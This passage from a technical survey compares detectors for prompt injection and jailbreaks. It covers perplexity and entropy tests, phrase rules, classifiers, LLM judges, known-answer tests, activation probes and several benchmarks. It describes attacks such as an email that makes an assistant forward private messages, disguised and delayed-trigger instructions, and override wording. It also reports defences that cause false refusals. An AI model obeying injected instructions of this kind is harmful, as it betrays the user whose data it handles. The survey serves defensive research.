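The detector first computes the entropy at each token of the application's system prompt, which stays the same between requests. It takes the median of these values and a measure of their spread that a few extreme values hardly affect. For each token *t* of the user's message, it subtracts the median from the entropy and divides by the spread. The result, *r*ₜ, should vary around zero in ordinary text and stay positive through an attack string. A cumulative-sum test, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, then adds up the deviations:

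*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *r*ₜ − *k*), starting from *S*₀ = 0

The detector subtracts a constant allowance *k* at every step, and the total *S*ₜ never falls below zero. It raises an alarm when *S*ₜ reaches a limit *h*.

Suppose *k* is 0 and *h* is 6. Four ordinary tokens with deviations of 0.2, −0.6, 0.9 and −1.0 give totals of 0.2, 0, 0.9 and 0. If each token of an attack string then deviates by 0.8, the total reaches 6.4 at the eighth token and triggers the alarm. One isolated deviation of 4 would not trigger it. The detector also estimates that the attack began just after the total was last zero. With *k* at 0.5, each attack token would add only 0.3 and the alarm would take 20 tokens. A larger allowance therefore suppresses small fluctuations but may cause the detector to miss a short attack. The same test can run over the turns of a conversation, with one score per turn.

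For their main test, Alshaalan and Rodrigues combined 1,012 attacks from five search methods with 1,012 harmless prompts for each of six open models. They chose harmless prompts whose perplexities matched those of the fluent attacks, so overall perplexity did no better than guessing, with AUCs of 0.46 to 0.51. The table compares the entropy detector with the best windowed filter for each model.

| Model | Windowed perplexity, F1 / AUC | Entropy changes, F1 / AUC |
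|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.74 / 0.77 | 0.82 / 0.88 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.74 / 0.78 | 0.80 / 0.87 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.77 / 0.85 | 0.77 / 0.82 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.77 / 0.84 | 0.80 / 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.83 / 0.91 | 0.85 / 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.80 / 0.85 | 0.85 / 0.91 |

Half of the prompts were attacks, so a detector that flagged everything would score an F1 of 0.67. The entropy detector beat that score on every model, but its lead over the windowed filter ranged from a clear gain on LLaMA-2-7B to a tie in F1 on Vicuna-7B. The entropy detector was better than windowed filters at locating attacks. On LLaMA-2-7B, about 80% of the prompts it flagged were attacks where the alarm came inside the added string, not before it. For windowed filters, the share was 17% to 46%.

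The improvement came mainly from adding up evidence over many tokens. When Alshaalan and Rodrigues used surprisal in the same cumulative-sum test on LLaMA-2-7B, F1 was 0.87, compared with 0.82 for entropy. They kept entropy because the system prompt supplies a baseline for it. The entropy detector lost its lead over the windowed filters when tested on attacks from a search method that had been left out when setting the threshold. Its F1 averaged 0.45 to 0.49, compared with 0.47 to 0.51 for the best windowed filter.

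These tests covered only strings added to the end of a user's message, and the paper leaves instructions injected into retrieved documents to future work. The detector also needs the model's probabilities at every token. A provider has these for its own models, but an application that uses someone else's API may not.

Because the provider's model computes these probabilities anyway, the detector takes little extra computation, and the provider can use it to choose which prompts need a slower check. Alshaalan and Rodrigues tried this with LLaMA Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, on 17,297 prompts, including 724 attacks. Sending only the more suspicious prompts to the classifier reduced the number of calls to it by 42%, while the detection rate fell from 85% to 82%.

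### An audit with fluent jailbreaks

In August 2026, Pratap and colleagues published an audit that tested six defences, including a perplexity filter, against jailbreaks that read as ordinary language. They collected 100 prompts, mostly from more than 40 public sources, that used devices such as role-play, invented personas and hypothetical scenarios. They sent each prompt to six open models and scored it at five filter thresholds, producing 3,000 records. The perplexity filter flagged none of these records, although 346 were successful jailbreaks.

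Pratap and colleagues attribute this failure to how the filter is deployed rather than how it is designed. They argue that it works against the unreadable strings it was built for but is unsuitable for fluent attacks, whose harmful content lies in their meaning. Their view is consistent with the caveat in Alon and Kamfonas's paper and with the readable attacks that passed the filter on Gemini 1.5.

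The 3,000 records consist of 100 prompts repeated 30 times each, so they provide less evidence than 3,000 different prompts would. Pratap and colleagues also conclude that no threshold could catch these attacks without rejecting most harmless traffic. This is plausible for fluent text, but they did not run harmless prompts through the filter, so they have no false-positive rate to support it.

### Distance from an application's usual prompts

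A fluent request can still be out of place in a particular application, like a question about culturing bacteria sent to the travel assistant. To detect this, the provider could compute perplexity with the application's context placed before the request, or with a model trained on the application's normal traffic. *Beyond Heavy Log Curation* (2026) applies this approach to computer logs, giving a model earlier entries as context and flagging a new entry if its perplexity is too high. The method relies on attacks changing the vocabulary, syntax or order of the entries, but a carefully worded prompt may not change any of these.

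An alternative is to compare meanings using embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes for a text, so that texts with similar meanings usually have similar lists. A common measure of the distance between two embeddings, *u* and *v*, is the cosine distance:

distance = 1 − (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| × |*v*|)

The distance is 0 when the two lists point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. The agency stores embeddings of past harmless prompts and finds the few closest to each new prompt. In an invented example, a question about a hotel refund lies at distances of 0.10, 0.12 and 0.14 from its three nearest neighbours, averaging 0.12. The bacteria question averages 0.58. If only 1% of new harmless prompts average more than 0.35, the agency can use 0.35 as its threshold.

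Measuring a prompt's distance to its nearest neighbours usually works better than measuring its distance to the overall average. If customers ask about both hotel fees and lost passwords, the average may lie between the two topics, far from any real question.

Embedding distance mainly measures whether a prompt's subject is unusual, so it can miss a fraudster who asks the travel assistant for a fake booking email, which is close to the assistant's normal subject. It can also miss one injected sentence in a long document, because a single embedding of the whole document may barely reflect that sentence. When the agency starts selling train tickets, questions about trains will look suspicious until it updates its examples. The method is less suited to a general chatbot, which has no narrow set of usual subjects. Operators can also use embedding distance to compare groups of prompts, such as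 a user's recent requests and her earlier ones.

There is little direct evidence that this method detects jailbreaks. Pratap and colleagues suggest researching embedding-based screening, but they did not test it.

### False alarms on code, mathematics and less common languages

Some harmless text is inherently hard to predict. Shi and colleagues name code, web addresses and mathematics as likely causes of false alarms, and doubt that one threshold or window size suits every topic. For example, if the scoring model splits random reference numbers into three-digit tokens, even a perfect model could give each token only a one-in-a-thousand probability. A list of these numbers would therefore have a perplexity of about 1,000, close to the threshold that worked best for Alon and Kamfonas.

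In a separate test on LLaMA-2-7B, Alshaalan and Rodrigues chose harmless prompts with higher perplexities than the fluent attacks. With the threshold that gave the best F1, a windowed filter flagged 99% of the harmless prompts. The entropy detector flagged 18% of them while catching 84% of the attacks. An 18% false-positive rate would still be far too high for blocking requests.

Languages that are rare in a model's training data raise a similar problem. The model predicts them less well, and its tokeniser (the program that divides text into tokens) may split their words into many small pieces. Alshaalan and Rodrigues used questions in several languages but left Swahili and Finnish out of this test to avoid extreme effects from tokenisation, so the false-positive rates do not cover two of the languages where problems seemed most likely.

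An overall false-positive rate can also hide the problem. Suppose 98% of a service's harmless prompts are in English and 2% are in Finnish. If the filter flags 0.6% of the English prompts and 20% of the Finnish ones, its overall rate is only about 1%.

Separate thresholds for each language and type of content would reduce these errors, but the provider would need enough harmless examples of each. It would also have to identify the language and type of content correctly, which is difficult when a short message mixes English, Finnish and code. With a higher threshold for code, attackers could avoid detection by putting a strange string inside a block of code.

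## Detecting instructions embedded in a request

An embedded instruction can be fluent and free of hidden characters, so checks on characters and perplexity may both miss it. It may also look exactly like an ordinary work request. Suppose an office assistant can read and send a user's email, and a supplier emails an invoice with the line "Please forward this to accounts." If the user asked for a summary of her unread email, the assistant should report the supplier's request without acting on it. If she asked the assistant to handle whatever her suppliers need today, forwarding the invoice is part of the task. A detector that reads only the email cannot distinguish these cases, so it either blocks forwarding the user wanted or allows an instruction she never approved.

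The source of the line also matters, because the same words would be a command if the user had typed them. Shi and colleagues describe a malicious version in which an email makes Gemini forward the user's private messages to an attacker. They point out that current models do not perfectly separate instructions from data. Even a model that never writes anything offensive could obey the attacker, because forwarding an email is in itself a legitimate command. Some models that were better at following instructions were also easier to attack.

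Researchers and companies have developed five main ways to detect embedded instructions. They differ in how much information they use besides the outside text.

### Phrase rules

A phrase rule is a pattern that matches particular wordings, such as a command to ignore previous instructions. The server runs every pattern over the text and lists the rules that matched, often with a severity for each. The rules are fast, and a reviewer can see exactly which words triggered a match.

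In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Munirathinam (2026) tested the rules in prompt-shield, an open-source detector, on 8,276 attack prompts from three public collections that were not used to design the rules. The rules caught 63% of the attacks. They did best where the wording was distinctive, catching about 92% of explicit commands to override earlier instructions and about 99% of attempts to extract private data. When the injected instruction looked like an ordinary task, they caught about 37% on average, ranging from 12% to 75% by type of attack. On another dataset of mostly paraphrased attacks, they caught 1 out of 60.

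The false alarm rate also depended heavily on the type of text. The rules flagged only 3 of 339 harmless sentences that contained words typical of attacks, but 56 of 176 harmless tasks for agents, many of which resembled administrative commands. The supplier's line would probably not match any rule about overriding instructions, and a rule broad enough to catch it would also flag much of an office's email.

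### Trained text classifiers

A classifier learns the difference between attacks and harmless text from labelled examples, so it can recognise some wordings that nobody wrote a rule for. Prompt Guard, which Meta released in 2024, labels a passage as benign, injection or jailbreak. PIGuard distinguishes only between injections and harmless text. *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) introduced this classifier under its earlier name, and *PIGuard* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presented the renamed version.

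PIGuard is built on DeBERTa, a small language model. DeBERTa converts the tokens of a passage into numbers that represent the whole, and a final layer turns these into a probability for each label. Li and Liu trained it on 61,089 harmless texts and 15,666 injections, mostly from 20 public datasets. Some formats that attackers use, such as spreadsheets, were rare in these datasets, so they had GPT-4o-mini write 435 extra examples in 17 formats. The classifier takes about 15 milliseconds per passage.

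Neither classifier receives the user's request, so they can't distinguish the two email cases. They also learn any features that separate the two groups in the training data, including features unrelated to attacks.

### Over-defence and counterexamples

Attack datasets contain the word "ignore" far more often than ordinary text does. A classifier can therefore score well by reacting to the word alone, and will then flag a programmer's question about whether she can ignore a warning in her code. ProtectAI's classifier, another open model, made this mistake. Li and Liu call the problem over-defence.

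To measure it, they built a test set called NotInject. They first ranked words by frequency in attack data and in harmless data, and picked those that ranked much higher in the attacks. GPT-4o-mini and three human reviewers removed words unrelated to prompt injection. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 339 harmless sentences, each with one, two or three of the remaining trigger words, and people checked them. The table shows 2024 results, which are out of date for products that have since changed.

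| Detector | NotInject sentences flagged | Other harmless text flagged | Attacks detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard | 99.1% | 73.2% | 97.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 43.4% | 13.8% | 48.6% |
| Lakera Guard | 12.4% | 9.1% | 53.2% |
| GPT-4o, asked to judge | 13.3% | 9.2% | 79.1% |
| PIGuard | 12.7% | 14.3% | 77.4% |

Prompt Guard flagged nearly everything, so its high detection rate is of little value here. Meta released a second version in 2025. According to *LlamaFirewall* (2025), Meta also uses LlamaFirewall, an open-source guardrail framework, in production as a final layer of defence for agents.

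PIGuard has a lower rate on NotInject because it was trained on harmless texts containing the words that mislead the classifier. To find those words, Li and Liu gave a trained classifier every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token cannot be an attack, so any token it flagged revealed a bias. They then had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless texts with random combinations of these tokens, added the texts to the training data and retrained the classifier from scratch.

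Adding the examples in extra formats raised the detection rate from 70% to 76%, but also raised the share of NotInject sentences flagged from 25% to 36%. Retraining from scratch with the counterexamples cut the share flagged to 13% and raised the detection rate to 77%. Continuing to train the existing classifier on the counterexamples cut the share flagged only to 32%.

The improvement may be larger on NotInject than in use, because GPT-4o-mini wrote both the counterexamples and the test sentences. Shire and Kim later found that training on counterexamples nearly eliminated over-defence on specially prepared prompts but left much of it on prompts from public collections. PIGuard also flagged 14% of ordinary harmless text in the 2024 tests, a rate far too high for a detector that blocks requests on its own.

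Similar shortcuts appear when developers train the main model to reject injected instructions. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that inserting one trigger token into a harmless prompt could increase false refusals by up to 50%. The rejection rate also rose from below 10% to as much as 90% when a harmless task came late in the prompt. Counterexamples that address only trigger words would not correct this position bias.

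### A language model as judge

A server can also use a general language model to check whether a passage contains an injected instruction. The model receives the passage and a question, and returns yes or no, sometimes with a reason. This method requires no training data, and the operator can change the question at any time. In Li and Liu's test, GPT-4o was slightly more accurate overall than PIGuard, but it took 7.9 seconds per passage, about 500 times as long as PIGuard.

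*DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) reports much worse results with Mistral-7B, a small open model, which was asked only whether the data contained injected instructions. It flagged between 89% and 100% of the harmless samples, depending on the kind of text. Mistral-7B dates from 2023, so this is weak evidence about current judges, but it shows that the method's accuracy depends on the model and the question.

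The answer to "Does this contain an instruction?" is the same for the supplier's email whatever the user wanted. The judge would do better if it were given the user's request and asked whether the email contains instructions that go beyond it. It would still have to interpret vague requests, such as "handle whatever my suppliers need". The judge also reads the attacker's text, which may include instructions meant for the judge.

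Developers can train a model specifically to detect embedded instructions. *WebAgentGuard* describes one that runs alongside a web-browsing agent, so the agent does not have to detect attacks while doing its own task. GPT-5 generated the training pages, which covered 164 topics and 230 visual styles. The model learned first from examples of reasoning about attacks, then through reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers.

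### Known-answer tests

Known-answer detection uses a model's tendency to follow injected instructions as a sensor. The server picks a random string, the secret key, and tells a detection model to repeat it once while ignoring the text that follows. It then adds the email. If the reply contains the key, the server treats the email as clean. If the key is missing, the email may have contained an instruction that the model followed instead. With detection model *g*, instruction *s*, key *k* and outside text *x*, the rule is:

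flag *x* if *k* does not appear in *g*(*s* followed by *x*)

An ordinary model may repeat the key despite the injected instruction, in which case the server misses the attack. It may also fail to repeat the key after harmless text, which causes a false alarm.

DataSentinel reduces both errors by training the detection model to be unusually easy to distract with injected instructions, while still repeating the key after clean text. The training is a game between this model and a simulated attacker. Let *D*(*x*) measure how far the detection model is from repeating the key after reading *x*, and let *A*(*x*) measure how far the application's own model is from giving the attacker's desired answer. The two sides then have these goals:

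attacker: choose *x* to minimise *D*(*x*) + α × *A*(*x*)

detector: minimise β × (average *D* on clean texts) − (average *D* on attacked texts)

The attacker wants the detection model to repeat the key, so that the text passes, and wants the application's model to carry out the injected task. Training the detector raises *D* on attacked texts and lowers it on clean ones. The weights α and β balance the terms, and Liu and colleagues set both to 1.

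They started with 500 short summarisation tasks and ran the game for three rounds. In each round, they chose one task as the injected one and searched for a string that would make the attack work when placed between the harmless text and the injected instruction. They then updated the detection model on the attacked and clean texts. This took about three hours on one graphics processor.

For the test, Liu and colleagues used seven language tasks, such as spam detection and summarisation, as both the user's task and the injected one. They used nine published attack methods to produce 35,700 attacked samples, which they compared with 700 clean ones. The table gives the range across tasks. Its last column covers NeuralExec, an attack that automatically searches for effective strings.

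| Detector | Harmless samples flagged | NeuralExec attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard, first version | 60% to 100% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B, asked to judge | 89% to 100% | 8% to 100% |
| Known-answer test, ordinary Mistral-7B | 1% to 10% | 0% to 21% |
| DataSentinel | 0% to 1% | 0% to 1% |

Across all nine attack methods, DataSentinel missed at most 7% of the attacks in any combination of tasks, and it raised one false alarm on the 700 clean samples. This is a very good result, but 700 samples are too few to confirm the much lower false-positive rates that a large service needs. The clean samples also came from standard datasets of sentences, reviews and text messages, so the result is weak evidence of how the detector would perform on an inbox full of legitimate requests. The detector never sees the user's task, so if the supplier's line distracted it from the key, it would flag the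 email in both cases.

DataSentinel worked poorly when an attacker who knew the method injected the same kind of task the user had asked for. When both tasks were to judge whether a text was positive or negative, it missed 87% of the attacks. Misleading text can be enough to change the answer in this case, so the attacker does not need to add a new instruction. *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (2025) also reports a structural weakness in known-answer detection that an attacker can exploit without access to the model's internals.

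### Comparing activations before and after outside content

A provider that runs its own model can inspect its activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for every token. *Get my drift?* (2024) describes TaskTracker, a method that uses activations to check whether outside content has changed the model's task.

The server first gives the model only the user's request and records the activations at the last token, across all layers. It then gives the model the request together with the email, records the activations again and calculates the difference:

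change = activations(request and email) − activations(request alone)

A probe, a small classifier that reads activations, turns this change into a score. In an invented example with two activations, the request alone gives (0.2, 0.5). Adding a clean email moves them to (0.3, 0.6), a change of (0.1, 0.1), while adding a poisoned one moves them to (1.1, 0.1), a change of (0.9, −0.4). If the probe multiplies the first change by 3 and the second by −2 and adds the results, the clean email scores 0.1 and the poisoned one 3.5. A real model has thousands of activations, and the probe learns its multipliers from examples with clean and poisoned content.

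TaskTracker also adds a prompt asking the model to list the requests it is about to carry out, so that the activations will represent its current task. The TaskTracker paper reports that this prompt may not be necessary.

Because the calculation includes the user's request, this method could in principle distinguish the two email cases. A move towards forwarding an invoice is suspicious after a request for a summary, but expected after a request to help suppliers. The probe can learn this difference only if its clean examples include instructions that the user authorised. Otherwise, it may learn to detect any instruction.

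The method also requires access to the model's activations, which an application that uses another company's API usually lacks. Each new model needs its own probe, so the 2024 results don't establish how well the method would perform on current models. A probe adds little computation of its own, which makes it suitable as a first stage before slower checks.

### Seven signals borrowed from other fields

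In April 2026, Munirathinam proposed supplementing phrase rules and classifiers with seven signals from other fields, reasoning that an attacker who evades one kind of detector may still trigger another that works differently. By the July revision of the paper, three of the signals had test results and a fourth existed as software.

| Field | Signal | Status in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bioinformatics | Wording that resembles a known attack after changes and insertions | Tested on several datasets |
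| Forensic linguistics | A sudden change of writing style within a document | Tested on several datasets |
| Materials science | Repeated scores just below the threshold from one source | Tested in one simulated series of attempts |
| Network security | A call to a decoy tool that has no legitimate use | Built, with software tests only |
| Economics | Detector scores weighted by past accuracy, as in a prediction market | Proposed |
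| Signal analysis and epidemiology | Abrupt changes in perplexity along the text | Proposed |
| Compiler theory | Untrusted text used in a sensitive tool call | Proposed |

The bioinformatics signal adapts a method for comparing genetic sequences. It aligns the text with 187 known attack phrases, giving 3 points for the same word and 2 for a listed synonym, and subtracting 1 for a mismatch or a gap. A four-word attack phrase with every word replaced by a listed synonym would still score 8 of a possible 12 points. On the dataset where phrase rules caught 1 of 60 attacks, adding this signal raised the number to 14, with no false alarms on 56 harmless texts. On NotInject, however, false alarms rose from 3 to 13 of 339. An attacker can also read the published synonym list and choose other words, which in a small test reduced detection from 19 of 20 attacks to none.

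The style signal is based on the assumption that an injected instruction has a different author from the rest of the document. It compares features such as word length, punctuation and capital letters between neighbouring stretches of 50 tokens. Combined with phrase rules, it caught all 30 attacks in a synthetic dataset, where many of the injected instructions were in capitals. Munirathinam then hid 30 paraphrased instructions in business documents, written in the same tone as the surrounding text. The style signal caught none of them. Phrase rules and the alignment signal together caught 22, including only 1 of the 6 instructions to reveal the system prompt.

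The materials-science signal treats repeated scores just below the blocking threshold as a sign that someone is testing the detector. In the simulation, ten texts from one source each scored 0.65 against a threshold of 0.7. The detector then lowered the threshold for that source and blocked an eleventh text that scored 0.63. The test confirms that the software works as designed, but does not measure detection or false-positive rates on real traffic.

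Munirathinam argues that any call to a decoy tool, with a name such as "admin_shell", proves an injection because no legitimate task needs the tool. The 20 software tests did not measure how often real agents call such tools by mistake. The software can also raise an alarm when a text merely mentions the tool's name, as a harmless security manual might.

The proposal from compiler theory addresses where an instruction came from more directly than the other untested proposals do. The application would label each piece of text with its source and block a sensitive tool call if its arguments came from an untrusted source. This could prevent the assistant from sending private data to an address supplied by an email. But if the user asked for help with her suppliers' requests, the assistant might need an address from a supplier's email. The labels would also have to stay attached when the model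 rewrites the text, and ordinary software for tracking strings cannot follow that rewriting.

### Splitting long documents

PIGuard accepts at most 512 tokens, roughly a page of English. To check a 10,000-token contract, the server has to split it into pieces, which can overlap like the windows of a perplexity filter. Starting a new 512-token piece every 256 tokens produces 39 pieces.

As with perplexity, an average over the pieces could hide a short attack, so the server can take the highest score instead. A harmless contract then has 39 chances to cause a false alarm. If the classifier flags 1% of harmless pieces and its errors are independent, the share of harmless contracts flagged is:

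1 − 0.99³⁹ ≈ 32%

Overlapping pieces share text, so their errors are not independent and the true share would probably be lower. If the errors were independent, keeping false alarms to 1% of contracts would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.026% per piece, and a threshold that strict would miss more attacks.

Munirathinam's style signal is the largest change in style between neighbouring stretches of text, so ordinary formatting can produce a high value. It flagged 2 of the 20 clean business documents. Both were wiki pages, where the style really does change when a list is followed by paragraphs.

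Splitting also removes context. One piece of a security manual may contain an example of an attack, while the sentence that introduces the example is in the previous piece. The server can therefore send a high-scoring piece, its surrounding text and the user's request to a slower judge before blocking anything. This second check can correct some false alarms, but it doesn't run on an instruction that the classifier missed in every piece.

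## How detectors perform on disguised and unfamiliar attacks

Researchers often test a detector on attacks that resemble the ones used to build it. Once it is deployed, attackers disguise known attacks, send kinds of text found in no training data, and try again after a failure, so the detector needs a separate test for each of these.

A disguise test changes the form of known attacks and measures how many the detector still catches. A test on unseen sources uses text from collections the detector was not trained on. In an adaptive test, the attacker sees the result of each attempt and uses it to revise the next one. A detector may do well on familiar misspellings and still miss an attack from a new source, so a good result on one test does not guarantee a good result on the others.

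Some disguises change characters, for example by using look-alike letters, which character cleaning can partly undo. Others encode, translate or paraphrase the text. A delayed condition leaves the wording readable but tells the model to act only when something happens later in the conversation.

### Disguises and false alarms in PIDS-Bench

PIDS-Bench, which Shire and Kim published in September 2026, tests seven detectors on single English prompts. Shire and Kim trained three of the detectors on 27,093 prompts, used the other four ready-made, and fixed every threshold before running the difficult tests. The table shows results at a threshold of 0.5 for the three they trained and at the default setting for the other four.

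| Detector | Disguised attacks caught | Harmless security-related prompts flagged | The same kind of prompt, reformatted, flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-frequency model (trained) | 97% | 41% | 79% |
| DistilBERT (trained) | 99% | 47% | 78% |
| DeBERTa (trained) | 99% | 38% | 81% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 91% | 22% | 45% |
| DeBERTa-PI | 97% | 80% | 100% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 32% | 15% | 33% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 48% | 18% | 22% |

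The 405 disguised attacks contained digits in place of letters, look-alike letters or invisible characters. The three trained detectors caught nearly all of them, but their training data included the same kinds of disguise. This shows that a detector can learn to recognise disguises it was trained on, but not how well it would handle new ones. Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard 3 did badly on the disguised attacks, but they also missed more than half of the attacks in the ordinary test, so the disguises may have made little difference.

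The false alarms are more serious. The harmless prompts discuss subjects such as system prompts, security and model behaviour without trying to manipulate anything. The word-frequency model gave a request for help writing a system prompt that would resist hijacking a 0.85 probability of being an attack. A set of simple phrase rules caught only 3.5% of the attacks in the ordinary test but flagged 23% of these harmless prompts, which suggests that security vocabulary itself causes some of the false alarms.

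Raising the threshold does not eliminate the false positives. In one training run, the DeBERTa detector gave 32% of the harmless prompts a score of at least 0.9, far above any moderate threshold. Shire and Kim trained each detector five times and searched the full range of thresholds for one that kept F1 at 0.95 or more on the ordinary test while flagging at most 10% of the security-related prompts from public collections. No detector met both conditions in any run, and the lowest average false-positive rate was 23%.

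Adding 419 harmless counterexamples to the training data reduced the DeBERTa detector's false-positive rate from 48% to 0.1% on prompts written for the benchmark, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on prompts from public collections. Some of the remaining false positives occur because harmless users also give models instructions. Among the public prompts, the detector flagged 59% of those with an explicit instruction, such as a request to play a role, and 25% of the rest.

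Shire and Kim wrapped prompts in JSON, surrounded them with other text or put an official-looking line in front, which roughly doubled the trained detectors' false-positive rates. The original prompts were already difficult, so the 78% to 81% in the table is not an estimate of the rate on ordinary reformatted text. The increase does show that a detector tested on plain messages may behave very differently on tool results, which often arrive as JSON.

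A change of subject could make a detector miss attacks or flag harmless text. DistilBERT caught only 44% of attacks phrased in programming terms, compared with at least 99% in medicine, law and finance. On legal text, it flagged an average of 25% of harmless passages, though this rate varied greatly between training runs. A single average score across all four subjects would hide both problems.

### Holding out whole collections

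A common way to test a detector is to pool several datasets, train on most of the examples and test on the rest. The test examples are new, but they come from the same sources as the training examples. Fomin (2026) measured how much this overstates a detector's performance in *When Benchmarks Lie*. He collected about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets of attacks and harmless text and merged two datasets that were nearly identical. He then trained a probe on all but one dataset and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each dataset in turn.

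A probe on Llama 3.1 8B reached an AUC of 0.996 with the usual method, but only 0.912 when whole datasets were held out. Across four models, the drop ranged from 8 to 16.5 points. On one dataset in which half the prompts were attacks, accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1%.

Datasets from different sources differ in formatting, length and subject, and a classifier can learn these differences instead of learning to recognise attacks. Six of Fomin's datasets contained only attacks and five contained only harmless prompts, so a classifier could label a work email correctly just by recognising that it came from one of the harmless datasets. A separate classifier could identify a prompt's dataset from the same activations 89% of the time. Fomin does not claim to have proved that this caused the whole drop. Removing 14 features that depended on particular datasets barely changed the result, and seven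 standard remedies failed to close the gap.

Results on one unseen dataset are also a poor guide to results on another. The Llama-based probe caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a collection of injections in tool results, without training on it. A probe on the smaller Qwen 3.5 2B caught none of them.

Fomin also tested two ready-made classifiers. ProtectAI's flagged only 4.2% of harmless prompts but caught just 8% of indirect injections, while Deepset's caught 99.8% of attacks but flagged 82.4% of harmless prompts. Detection rates also vary with the test data. ProtectAI's second version caught 86% of the attacks in the ordinary PIDS-Bench test and 49% of those in Li and Liu's.

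Fomin tested Llama 3.1 8B as a judge with four differently worded instructions, using 10,054 harmless prompts and indirect injections. With the least sensitive wording, the model detected 11% of the injections and flagged 1.4% of the harmless prompts; with the most sensitive, it detected 93% and flagged 18.9%. The most sensitive wording told the model to act as a security analyst, and it led the model to flag 91% of the harmless emails in one dataset. Much of the apparent gain thus came from flagging more prompts in general. Llama 3.1 8B is a small model from 2024, and a current judge could be less sensitive to wording. Operators should still measure both error rates again whenever they change the wording.

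### The same attack in different page views

Web agents add another source of variation because they read pages in different forms. An agent may receive the page's HTML code, a simplified text version in Markdown, a screenshot, or an accessibility tree, which lists the page's elements for software such as screen readers. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) compared detection across all four. Its benchmark contains 38,675 attacked pages, of which 32,187 carry injections found on live websites. Each attacked page has a clean copy that is identical except for the missing injection, so a detector cannot succeed by learning the topics or layouts of attacked pages.

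Chen and colleagues asked 16 models to classify the text views and trained a small detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, for comparison. Some of their results follow, each given as F1 and then false-positive rate.

| Detector | HTML | Markdown | Accessibility tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 0.98 / 1.4% | 0.93 / 7.4% | 0.93 / 5.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.92 / 14.3% | 0.91 / 15.1% | 0.92 / 13.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.88 / 25.3% | 0.90 / 21.0% | 0.87 / 27.6% |
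| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.87 / 4.0% | 0.85 / 3.8% | 0.84 / 4.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.20 / 1.4% | 0.26 / 6.5% | 0.23 / 4.7% |

Even the best general models raised too many false alarms to block pages on their own. How the page was presented also affected which attacks they missed, even though every version contained the full injection. In Markdown, detection fell by 14 to 16 percentage points for three subtler types of attack, including false claims about the tools available to the agent, but by only 4 points for explicit commands to ignore earlier instructions. Screenshots caused larger problems for some models, such as GPT-5.4 nano, which had an F1 of 0.78 on its best text view and 0.38 on screenshots.

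An operator could check several views of the same page. For GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, the detection rate rose from 74% to 88% when an attack counted as caught if any text view triggered a flag. This rule cannot reduce false alarms and may increase them.

The injection and the page can also differ in language. In 24.4% of the page pairs they share no language, usually because the injection is in English and the page is not. A mismatch might help a detector, but ordinary pages mix languages too. The main scores pool all languages, so a high average could hide poor results in a rare language.

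BrowseSafe-Guard's lead may be overstated because the model was trained on pages from the same benchmark. Fomin's results suggest that its scores would fall on pages from elsewhere. Chen and colleagues' method of finding the live injections also favours recognisable attacks. They started with pages flagged by a deployed browser agent's classifier or a set of 25 text patterns, then kept those that three language models mostly judged to be attacks. An injection that none of these methods recognised would be missing from the benchmark.

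### Delayed instructions and document length

An instruction with a delayed condition has no effect when the model first reads it. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether detectors recognise such instructions in documents. With thresholds set to flag 1% of harmless documents, Prompt Guard 2 caught 53% of the delayed instructions, PIGuard caught 40%, and PIShield, a probe, caught 13%.

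Prompt Guard 2 caught only 16.5% of delayed instructions at its default threshold, in large part because the threshold was too high. Its AUC of 0.95 means that it usually scored delayed instructions above harmless text, but most of their scores were still low. After training on examples of delayed instructions, Prompt Guard 2 caught 88% at the 1% setting and PIGuard caught 90%. The test instructions came from the same generator as the training examples, so these results do not show that the detectors would recognise other delayed attacks.

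Szczepaniak and colleagues also built their own detector, DeFuse, which scores overlapping windows of 15 words and keeps the highest score. They tested it on 500 harmless and 500 attacked documents at each of seven lengths, all cut from the same collection of emails. The table shows the results for four of those lengths, with the threshold fixed at 0.5.

| Document length | AUC | Harmless documents flagged |
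|---|---|---|
| 20 words | 1.000 | 6.4% |
| 100 words | 1.000 | 30.6% |
| 500 words | 1.000 | 85.6% |
| 2,000 words | 0.998 | 100% |

DeFuse ranked attacked documents above harmless ones almost perfectly at every document length. But a longer document has more windows that can cause a false alarm, so it scores higher even if it is harmless. By 2,000 words, every harmless document scored above the threshold.

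The table also shows how document length could make a test result misleading. If a researcher compared 20-word harmless messages with 2,000-word attacked documents, DeFuse would flag 6.4% of the messages and essentially all of the documents. This would look like a good result, even though DeFuse would flag the long documents just as often with the attacks removed. A trained classifier could similarly learn that long texts are usually attacks. Szczepaniak and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing documents of nearly the same length, and the clean copies in BrowseSafe++ serve a similar purpose.

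A service therefore has to adjust the threshold to the length of the document. Szczepaniak and colleagues tested a threshold chosen on emails. When they cut all documents to 100 words, it flagged between 3.6% and 8.5% of harmless texts from four other sources. At the documents' natural lengths, it flagged 46% of Wikipedia articles and 84% of long government reports.

The type of document mattered as well as its length. PIGuard caught about 1% of the items containing delayed instructions in records of a working agent, where much of the text was tool output, compared with 40% of the documents in the first test. PIShield was the weakest of the three ready-made detectors on documents but the best on agent records, where it cut the share of successful attacks from 34% to 10%.

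### Attackers who revise their attempts

All the tests so far use a fixed set of attacks. Fomin reports that Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, got past twelve recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection by adapting their attacks to each target.

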